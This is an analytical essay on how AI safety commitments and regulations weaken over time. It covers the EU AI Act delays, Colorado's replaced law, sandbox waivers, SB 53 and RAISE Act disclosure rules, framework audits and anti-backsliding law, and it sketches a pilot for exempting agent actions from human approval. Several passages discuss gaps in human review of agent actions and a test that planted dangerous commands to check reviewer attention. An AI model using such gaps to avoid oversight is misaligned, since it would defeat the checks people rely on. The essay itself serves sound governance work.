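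According to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's August 2026 Compliance Split*, the EU's data protection authorities warned that delays would be a regulatory backslide, and civil society groups argued that delays would weaken fundamental rights. If a faulty hiring system rejects someone in early 2027, that person won't have the protection the Act originally promised by then. The delay also rewarded slower companies, which could put off spending that competitors had already made to prepare for August. Companies that expect another delay have less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

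Some of the protection lost during a delay may be lost permanently. The Act as adopted exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If such a cut-off moves with the start date, systems sold during the delay are also exempt on the same terms.

The missing standards were a problem, and it seems unfair to punish companies for failing to follow guidance that didn't exist. But companies that will have to follow the standards also help write them, and they benefit if the work takes longer. The Commission originally proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so nobody can now delay the duties merely by leaving a standard unfinished. However, if the standards are late again in 2027, the argument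 for another postponement will be as good as it was in 2026.

### Colorado replaces a law that never applied

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that their high-risk systems did not discriminate unlawfully, and to assess the effects of those systems every year. Governor Jared Polis worried about the costs to businesses and local governments and called a special legislative session in August 2025. Lawmakers could not agree on amendments, so they postponed the law to 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

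The law missed its second deadline too. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it. Four days later lawmakers introduced a replacement that drew on recommendations from a working group Polis had convened, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Polis signed it on 14 May. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the 2024 Act will therefore never take effect.

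Colorado's new law starts on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. People can correct inaccurate personal information behind an adverse decision and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt and that individuals can't sue.

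Even the new date is uncertain, because the state's attorney general has to write rules before the law can be enforced. LawFuel reported in June that a court stay covered this rulemaking.

Colorado's legislators repealed the 2024 Act openly, so the outcome isn't erosion in the strict sense. But the earlier delay probably made the repeal easier, because the Act had never applied and nobody had yet benefited from it. Companies could estimate what the annual assessments would cost, but because the delay meant none had to carry one out, nobody knew how much discrimination the assessments would have uncovered. Enforcing the Act against large companies for a few months would have taught legislators more than postponing it for everyone.

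However, the replacement had support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and lawmakers had been trying to revise the old law since 2024. The court order also meant they had to choose between a narrower law that might survive and a broad one they could not enforce.

### Sandboxes and waivers

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act as adopted required every EU country to set up at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2026, according to Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*.

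Under Article 57 of the Act, the company and a national authority first agree on a plan. The company then develops and tests its system for a limited time, normally before selling it. The authority supervises the work, advises on how to meet the Act's requirements, and can suspend the tests if it finds serious risks that the company can't reduce. The company remains liable for damage to other people, but if it follows the plan and the official guidance in good faith, the authority will not fine it for breaching the Act. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. The company can use this report as evidence that its product complies.

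The trial exemption is narrow, since the company avoids fines only while it works towards meeting the full rules. Its main weakness is that an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so outsiders may never hear about the trials that went badly.

In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for waivers from particular federal regulations that affect their AI products. Applicants would have to explain how they would reduce foreseeable risks. The agency responsible for the regulation would decide. If it refused, the company could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would have the final say, according to Lawfare. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*. With all four renewals, a waiver could last ten years.

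Cruz introduced the bill on 10 September 2025. It was still a proposal in February 2026, according to AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

Some existing federal rules probably do need exceptions. For example, a vehicle rule may require controls that only a human driver would use. Cruz describes the programme as a space "bounded by guardrails for safety and accountability" in a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz* page. Companies would have to report within 72 hours any incident that harmed people's health, damaged their property or involved unfair or deceptive trade practices. The ten-year maximum is also a limit that the waivers for American slaughter lines never had.

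Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* quotes an advocacy group that objects to automatic approval of any waiver an agency fails to decide within 90 days. An agency with too few staff would then exempt companies by falling behind. Sabel and Zeitlin favour the reverse, a penalty default under which a company that failed to report would return to the old rule.

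The same group objects that the White House office could use the results of the trials to recommend that Congress repeal or amend the underlying regulations. Trials ought to inform the law, but this office could overrule an agency that thought a waiver unsafe and then judge whether the waiver had worked. It would rely mostly on reports of actual harm, and if harm is rare, a few years without such reports would be weak evidence that the waiver was safe.

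### What developers must disclose when they change a framework

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American law to regulate frontier safety frameworks. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to it, they must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

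This turns some silent revisions into violations but leaves gaps. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change counts. The law also doesn't require the developer to list changes or keep the old version online, so an outsider who wants to know whether a "must" has become a "may" needs a saved copy.

SB 53's 30-day disclosure deadline runs from the date of the change, so the public can learn of a change after it has already had an effect. Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and announced the change at the time. Under SB 53's deadline, it could have waited until about three weeks after the release to disclose it.

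New York's RAISE Act will apply the same 30-day rule from 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting duties.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it applied to anyone. Amendments signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. One benefit is that developers now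 face similar rules in New York and California. Unlike New York, though, California protects employees who report violations, who may be the only people who can see that a company has stopped following its framework.

The EU relies on a voluntary code to spell out what the AI Act requires from providers of the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must record how and why they changed their framework, whether or not the change is material. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

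| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the AI Act |
| Changes covered | Material ones | Material ones | All |
| Notice | To the public within 30 days | To the public within 30 days | To the AI Office within five business days, with a public summary only if necessary |
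| Reasons | A published justification | A published justification | A changelog of how and why |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the Code, but the AI Act allows fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Is a weaker version allowed? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is still state of the art |

Neither state forbids a developer to weaken its framework. A developer could replace "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" and still comply with the law if it published a reason within 30 days, even a bad one. Both states fine developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, but this gives developers a reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. A developer that expects to break a promise can also avoid the fine by changing the promise first.

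The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity and lawsuits may well matter more to them.

The EU Code comes closest to a minimum standard, since signatories must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art". The Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, and defines best practice as what providers of these models accept at the time. If the leading developers all loosened their frameworks, best practice could therefore weaken too, although published research on safer methods would still count. The standard does not depend on the original version of a developer's framework. Providers can also show that they comply with the AI Act without following the Code. The Commission has been able to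 enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

SB 53 guards one of its duties against weakening. California may let developers report safety incidents under a federal rule instead, but only if that rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and it must withdraw the option if the federal rule no longer meets that standard. Legislators could have written a similar test for changes to a developer's framework, like the tests in some other fields' anti-backsliding rules.

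*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), a bill Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. A developer with a strict framework could still weaken it to the minimum, but no further.

The federal government could also remove the state rules. An executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. If a challenge succeeded, developers could again revise their frameworks without explaining why.

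### A legal framework beside a voluntary policy

A developer can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the document it publishes to comply with the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

There is a good reason to keep voluntary safety policies separate from legal compliance documents. If every safety promise exposes a company to fines, its lawyers will want fewer and weaker promises, whereas a voluntary policy can include goals that the company may not reach. Legal compliance is also a poor guide to good practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53 in one template, but METR warns that it doesn't believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

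But this arrangement is also a form of layering. The compliance framework has deadlines and penalties, so staff have more reason to follow it when time is short, and the voluntary policy may gradually matter less. If a developer's strictest promises appear only in the voluntary policy, it can argue that it is free to weaken them without publishing a justification and break them without a fine, and someone who checked only the compliance framework would see no change.

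SB 53 may still cover some of these promises. It defines a framework as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Many voluntary policies also fit that definition, so California's attorney general could argue that such a policy is part of the framework, whatever its title. A developer would reply that it had clearly designated another document as its framework.

The law also forbids materially misleading statements, wherever they appear, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the imaginary laboratory were a large Californian developer and its approvals guarded against catastrophic harm, it might have to correct the statement "Humans approve the outside actions of our agents", but it could still let its agents take seven in ten of those actions without approval.

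## How to detect and prevent erosion

California and New York let developers decide which changes to their safety frameworks are material, so outsiders need their own way to check those changes. Zhu has worked out most of a method for checking published frameworks. Checking what a company actually does is harder because it requires access to the company's records or staff.

### Auditing the text

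An audit starts with a saved copy of the original version. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had put a changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the company's account of what it changed. Zhu stored each file with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. The Midas Project keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies didn't announce.

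The auditor then splits each duty into its parts, such as the trigger, the scope and the person who decides, and looks for changes to any of them. The auditor needs to set rules for borderline cases beforehand. For example, Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as part of the duty, so dropping an item counts as a material change, but treats a list introduced by "for example" as illustration. Zhu also counts a duty as weakened if a revision makes it stricter in one respect and looser in another. Leaving out these 54 mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings only slightly, from 75% to 70%.

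Each new version should be compared with the previous one, the original and the strictest so far. Suppose the imaginary laboratory first promised to keep its agents' logs for 30 days, then raised this to 90, and later cut it to 60 and then 45. The 45-day period is longer than the original and a quarter shorter than the previous one, but only the comparison with the strictest version shows that the laboratory has halved the longest period it promised. Zhu compared only consecutive versions, which shows each change but not the total.

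To check the reliability of the results, Zhu had two other language models recode a sample of fifty commitments. They scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a commitment had materially changed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the developer had disclosed the change in cases that required a judgement, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a promise changed than that the developer failed to disclose it. No other person coded the documents independently, so anyone who plans to accuse a company should have a second person read both texts.

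Developers could save auditors most of this work by publishing a redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked. Anthropic has done so for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced 61 commitments through one of the redlined revisions and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's two written summaries omitted or only partly identified two of them. But a redline also marks every trivial edit, so readers still have to work out which edits matter.

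Zhu proposes legally requiring developers to list each material change to a safety commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since a developer's staff know what they rewrote. No law requires it yet, although the EU's AI Office already receives enough information to produce such lists itself.

### Checking practice

Many exceptions never appear in a published policy, because managers grant them in memos or software settings. A company can track them in a single register that lists each waiver's owner, reason, expiry date and number of renewals. The register should also record how much activity each waiver covers. The laboratory's register would have listed a three-month pilot that now applied to every team, covered seven in ten outside actions and had no expiry date. That entry would have been hard to defend, even though each decision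 behind it had seemed reasonable to the managers.

A waiver register is of little use if nobody acts on it. NASA kept a record of its shuttle waivers, yet more than a third had gone ten years without review. A company could avoid this by having software end each waiver on its expiry date. Registers can also fill with trivia, as NASA's did, which makes the serious waivers harder to find. No AI developer appears to publish a waiver register, so for now the register is only a proposal.

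An auditor can sample individual decisions to check whether a company follows its written commitments. If 5% of outside actions lack the required approval, a random sample of 60 will include at least one unapproved action about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). Auditors need far fewer records to detect breaches than to measure accidents, because breaches of a rule are usually much more common than the accidents it is meant to prevent.

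A record of approval doesn't prove that anyone paid attention. Anthropic tested attention by planting dangerous commands among its coding agent's harmless requests, and a company could test its own reviewers the same way. It would have to make sure that a planted action can't do harm if a reviewer approves it. Some employees will resent being tested, though they may mind less if the company uses the results to reduce their workload rather than to punish them.

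Employees may know about an exception long before an auditor does. They need a way to report it to someone outside the management line that granted it, and protection when they do. The person who receives the report must also have the power to act. The evening before the Challenger launch, for example, engineers recommended a delay, but managers went ahead.

| Step | Can an outsider do it? | Used for AI so far? |
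|---|---|---|
| Save and compare consecutive versions | Yes, if the policy is public | Yes, by Zhu and the Midas Project |
| Compare with the original and the strictest version | Yes, if someone saved them | Not systematically |
| Keep a waiver register | No, but the company could publish it | Apparently only proposed |
| Sample decisions | Only with access to logs | Some outside reviews, but no routine audits of whether companies keep their policies |
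| Plant test requests | Only with the company's help | Yes, with paid testers of Claude Code |
| Protect staff who report problems | No, but an outside body can receive reports | Yes, by law in California |

### Laws that forbid weaker standards

Detection alone does not stop a company or regulator from openly weakening a commitment. An anti-backsliding rule forbids replacing a standard with a weaker one. The United States has had two such rules since 1987, when Congress passed one for water pollution and one for household appliances.

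Under the Clean Water Act, a regulator generally can't weaken the limits in a factory's discharge permit when renewing or modifying it. Such a rule could preserve mistakes, so the Act includes exceptions. According to the text on the Environmental Protection Agency's website, a limit may be weakened if the factory has changed substantially, or if new information would have justified a weaker limit from the start. The regulator can also correct certain technical and legal mistakes, and allow for events that the permit holder can't control or reasonably remedy. A factory may also qualify if it installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still missed the limit. Even then, the new limit can't be weaker than current national guidelines require or cause a breach of water quality standards.

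New regulations, guidance or test methods don't count as new information under this law. A similar rule for AI would prevent a developer from weakening a safeguard just because it redesigned its own tests.

If these exceptions had applied to Anthropic's revisions, the company would probably have been allowed to extend its testing interval from three months to six in 2024, because a year's experience had shown that the short deadline led to hasty tests. It would have had more trouble excluding all sophisticated insiders from its security standard in 2025, because its reasons were just as true when it wrote the standard. It could have defended dropping its unilateral pause commitment in 2026 by arguing that it couldn't control careless rivals. People disagree about whether that argument justified the change, so someone other than Anthropic would have had to decide.

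### How agencies get around a locked standard

The appliance law is stricter. When the Department of Energy revises an efficiency standard, it may not raise a product's maximum energy use or lower its required efficiency. The department tried to weaken a standard, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the attempt in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Spencer Abraham* (2004).

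Congress had set a minimum efficiency of 10 for most central air conditioners on the SEER scale, where a higher number means less energy for the same cooling. On 22 January 2001, the Department of Energy published a new minimum of 13, which manufacturers would have to meet from 2006. Eleven days later, under a new administration, it postponed the rule's effective date. In April it suspended that date indefinitely, and in 2002 it withdrew the rule and set the minimum at 12. An air conditioner rated 12 uses about 8% more energy than one rated 13 (13 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.08).

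The department argued that the anti-backsliding rule didn't yet protect the stricter standard, because the standard had never taken effect. The Second Circuit held instead that the protection began when the standard was published. If the department were right, it could escape the rule forever by suspending each new standard or starting a series of "reconsiderations". The court also decided that it had the power to review the postponements, observing that changing a standard's effective date could amount to amending or rescinding the standard.

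The final minimum of 12 was still stricter than Congress's original 10, so an auditor who compared it only with the original baseline would have recorded an improvement. The department is now relying on that comparison. In May 2025 it proposed weakening or withdrawing many appliance standards, partly on the grounds that the law protects only the levels Congress set. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) objects that the law also covers products the department added later, for which Congress set no level. This is a strong argument, though the article is openly hostile to the proposals and no court appears to have ruled on them. As of November, the department was still considering the cutbacks, according to *DOE Energy Efficiency Rollbacks Portend Clashes With States* (Lev, Hodges and Neal, 2026).

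The department has found other ways around the rule. In 2025 it held back an electric motor standard that one of its officials had signed and made public but that had not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The efficiency campaigner Andrew deLaski asked in Utility Dive, "When is a rule final?" The department also argues that the protection doesn't apply to products that Congress never listed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026), two of the department's rules on this subject have already taken effect and deregulated whole product categories.

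Congress can also cancel the department's standards, as it did in 2025 with three recent ones, including one for commercial refrigerators, in separate votes. An anti-backsliding rule of this kind therefore wouldn't have stopped the EU or Colorado from postponing their AI laws, because their legislators voted for the delays. At most, it would have stopped a regulator from postponing them alone.

### Mistakes, drift and the fear of being locked in

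Unlike the rules for water permits, the appliance law has no list of exceptions, so it is more likely to preserve mistakes. Regulators' forecasts can be badly wrong. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2016 the department expected the most efficient option for industrial pumps to save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years. By 2021 it expected about a third less. A standard based on such a forecast could cost more than it is worth, but the department could not relax it. In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department revoke standards that fail a four-part test. A few narrow exceptions might have reduced the pressure for such a bill.

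After the 2004 ruling, the head of the air-conditioning manufacturers' association complained to the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the court had decided the matter "on process rather than on the impact of the regulation". He was right that the court did not consider whether 13 was a better minimum than 12. But an anti-backsliding rule is meant to settle that question before the standard is published, when opponents can still argue against the standard.

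A rule whose text is locked can also lose or change its effect as the world changes. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) describes a $10 limit on lawyers' fees that Congress set in 1864 to protect Civil War veterans from overcharging. Inflation has since reduced its value by more than 95%, and the limit now keeps veterans from getting a lawyer. An AI rule that applied only above a fixed amount of computing power could likewise miss dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less. An anti-backsliding rule that protected only the number would not prevent this, so it should also state the number's purpose and require periodic checks that the number still serves it.

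Companies may also promise less because they fear being locked in. *Antibacksliding*, an article in Environmental Law Reporter, compares a discharge permit to a contract and warns permit holders to examine the limits carefully before agreeing. AI developers have even more reason to be cautious, because they write their own frameworks and can leave a promise out. Anthropic, for instance, already presents some safeguards only as recommendations to the whole industry.

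On the other hand, Legal Planet points out that companies have more reason to look for cheaper ways to comply if they can't lobby for a weaker standard. Legislators could keep that incentive and reduce the fear by locking in only a legal minimum, much as the New York bill on minimum standards would. For promises above the minimum, they could require six months' notice before a weaker version takes effect, so that a developer could still change its mind, but not just before a release. Both ideas are untested for AI.

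### Expiry dates and routine renewal

Automatic expiry is less rigid than an anti-backsliding rule because it allows an exemption but requires supporters to make their case again when the exemption ends. Expiry can lead to a real decision, as it did in Stockholm, which lifted its road charge on the promised date and then let people vote. The line-speed waivers for hog plants also had end dates, but the meat inspection agency kept postponing those dates and eventually dropped them.

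Such cases can't establish how often an expiry date leads to a serious review. The appliance law offers related evidence on a larger scale. Since 2007, it has required the department to reconsider each standard within six years of its last revision. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's 2021 report to Congress listed 33 late rulemakings, or roughly half of its standards, and 25 of these had missed the deadline for periodic review. The department says it usually needs at least three years to revise a standard, which is at least half of the six-year cycle. A fixed deadline evidently doesn't guarantee that an agency will have time to meet it.

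The old standards continued to apply when the department missed those deadlines. If each standard had expired when its review was late, more than a third would have disappeared by 2021 without anyone deciding that they were useless. Executive Order 14270 nevertheless directs federal agencies to add conditional expiry dates to certain regulations. A missed review should leave a safeguard in place but end an exemption.

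If exemptions expire too often, renewal can become routine, because a committee that has to renew forty every month will soon stop reading them. The time before an exemption expires should depend on how long it takes to collect useful evidence. A company could also limit the number of renewals, or narrow an exemption at each renewal unless new evidence supports it. The temporary exemptions for ozone-depleting chemicals shrank in this way as substitutes became available. The EU's regulatory sandboxes for AI already have time limits. The American SANDBOX Act would set a ten-year maximum but is still a proposal.

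To learn whether expiry dates improve decisions, researchers could follow a large group of exemptions, some with expiry dates and some without. They would have to record both how many ended and whether anyone collected new evidence before each renewal. Expiry dates have worked when someone renews an exemption after careful study, but in a register that renewal looks the same as one a busy manager approved in two minutes.

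### Who approves a weaker safeguard

In NRDC v. Abraham, the Second Circuit objected that the Energy Department's reading of the statute would have let the department control when a limit on its own power began. A company has the same conflict of interest when the manager who wants a faster product decides whether to relax that product's safeguards. The decision should belong to someone who doesn't gain from the change, such as a safety committee that reports to the board.

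Few AI developers have committed to arrangements of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. The median score for governance was 20%. A developer that copied its peers' best governance practices would score 75%, so most developers could improve without inventing anything new. But these scores measure published promises, and a company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention.

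It is also hard to prove that independent approval prevents erosion. The Columbia accident inquiry recommended it, but an inquiry into one disaster can't show how well it would have worked. Independent reviewers take longer and know less about the product, and they often rely on the people they review for information. Anthropic has tried a version of independent approval for AI by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain decisions to proceed.

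A reviewer can also make approval depend on a compensating safeguard that addresses the same harm. In the hog plants, for example, enough extra workers could offset a faster line, and in Claude Code a classifier replaced human approval. But a company or regulator may later drop the compensating safeguard and keep the exemption, as the US Department of Agriculture has proposed for most of the conditions of its line-speed trial. To prevent this, the approval can state that the exemption ends if the compensating safeguard is removed.

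Giving reasons for changes is the easiest safeguard and the one that AI law has adopted most widely, but it may not do much by itself. By Zhu's strict criterion, 60% of material changes were silent in three revisions published before California's law took effect, and 67% were silent in five published afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to conclude that the law made things worse. A company can also give a sincere and persuasive reason for one change while failing to mention ten others. Reasons are more useful when the company also lists every change and says what evidence would persuade it to reverse them.

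### A charter for the laboratory's pilot

Suppose the imaginary laboratory could start again. Employees still approve every outside action its agents take. The agents send about 20,000 calendar invitations and replies to existing contacts a month, and managers want to exempt these from approval. Before the pilot begins, the safety committee signs a charter.

| Term | What the charter requires |
|---|---|
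| Question | Does the agent make fewer than one serious error in 10,000 of these actions without prior approval, and how much time does the exemption save? |
| Serious error | A message that reveals confidential information, commits the company to a payment or causes comparable harm |
| Participants | All teams, so that careful volunteers can't distort the result |
| Comparison group | A computer selects half of the actions at random, and employees approve these as before |
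| Number of runs | 32,000 actions without approval |
| Checks | Reviewers read each of those actions within two working days and must catch at least 95% of planted errors |
| Stopping rule | One serious error, a late review or too many missed planted errors ends the exemption for everyone |
| End date | Four months after the start, with no extension |
| On expiry | Software restores approval for all actions, whether or not anyone has analysed the results |
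| Decision | The safety committee decides whether to make the exemption permanent and publishes its reasons and the data to all staff |
| Conditions that survive | Monthly checks of 1,000 random actions, planted errors, the stopping rule and a new pilot for each new model |

The limit of one serious error in 10,000 actions would allow two a month if the exemption became permanent. The committee has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable, because statistics can't settle the question. By the rule of three, about 30,000 actions without a serious error would be enough to show that the error rate is within the limit, if reviewers caught every error. If they catch only a share s of the errors, n clean reviews give an upper bound of about 3/(n × s) on the error rate. With s = 0.95, the laboratory needs about 31,600 actions, which the charter rounds up to 32,000.

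Careless reviewers would make the pilot much less informative. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the laboratory's reviewers did no better, 32,000 reviews that found no errors would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 1,450. The planted errors, which test the reviewers, are therefore as important as the number of runs.

Random selection fixes another weakness in the original pilot, in which nobody refused anything once the exemption began. Under the charter, employees continue to refuse actions in the comparison group, so the committee can see what approval still prevents. However, employees who review half as many messages may pay more attention to each, which might make approval look more useful than it was under the old rule.

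At 10,000 unapproved actions a month, the pilot needs a little over three months. The original pilot covered one team and 2,000 actions in three months. At that pace, it would have needed four years. Including every team exposes more people to possible errors, but the stopping rule limits the damage. If the true rate were one serious error in 2,000 actions, the first would occur after six days on average.

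The charter requires a lot of review time. At 20 seconds per message, reading 32,000 messages takes about 178 hours, so the laboratory may save little or no time during the pilot. The stopping rule will also reject some exemptions that are safe enough. An agent with a true error rate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time.

Managers should be able to repeat a failed pilot if they have fixed the cause. But an exemption with an error rate right at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each pilot, and a more than 20% chance of passing at least one of five. The waiver register should therefore count failed pilots as well as renewals, and the committee should ask for more evidence after each failure.

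If the committee makes the exemption permanent, the remaining checks take much less time. Reading 1,000 messages a month takes less than six hours. If the error rate later rose to one in 1,000, these checks would have about a 94% chance of finding a serious error within three months. The permanent exemption would still cover only calendar invitations and replies to existing contacts. To include purchases or code uploads, the managers would have to propose a new charter with its own limit, because one bad code upload could do far more harm than one bad email.

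No AI developer appears to have published a charter like this for relaxing one of its own safeguards, so the total burden of following one is a guess. The clause on new models would probably cause the most trouble. A laboratory that changed its model every three months would never finish a pilot before it had to start the next one. It could shorten the pilot by replaying old messages to the new model, but that would mostly reveal the kinds of error the laboratory already knew about.
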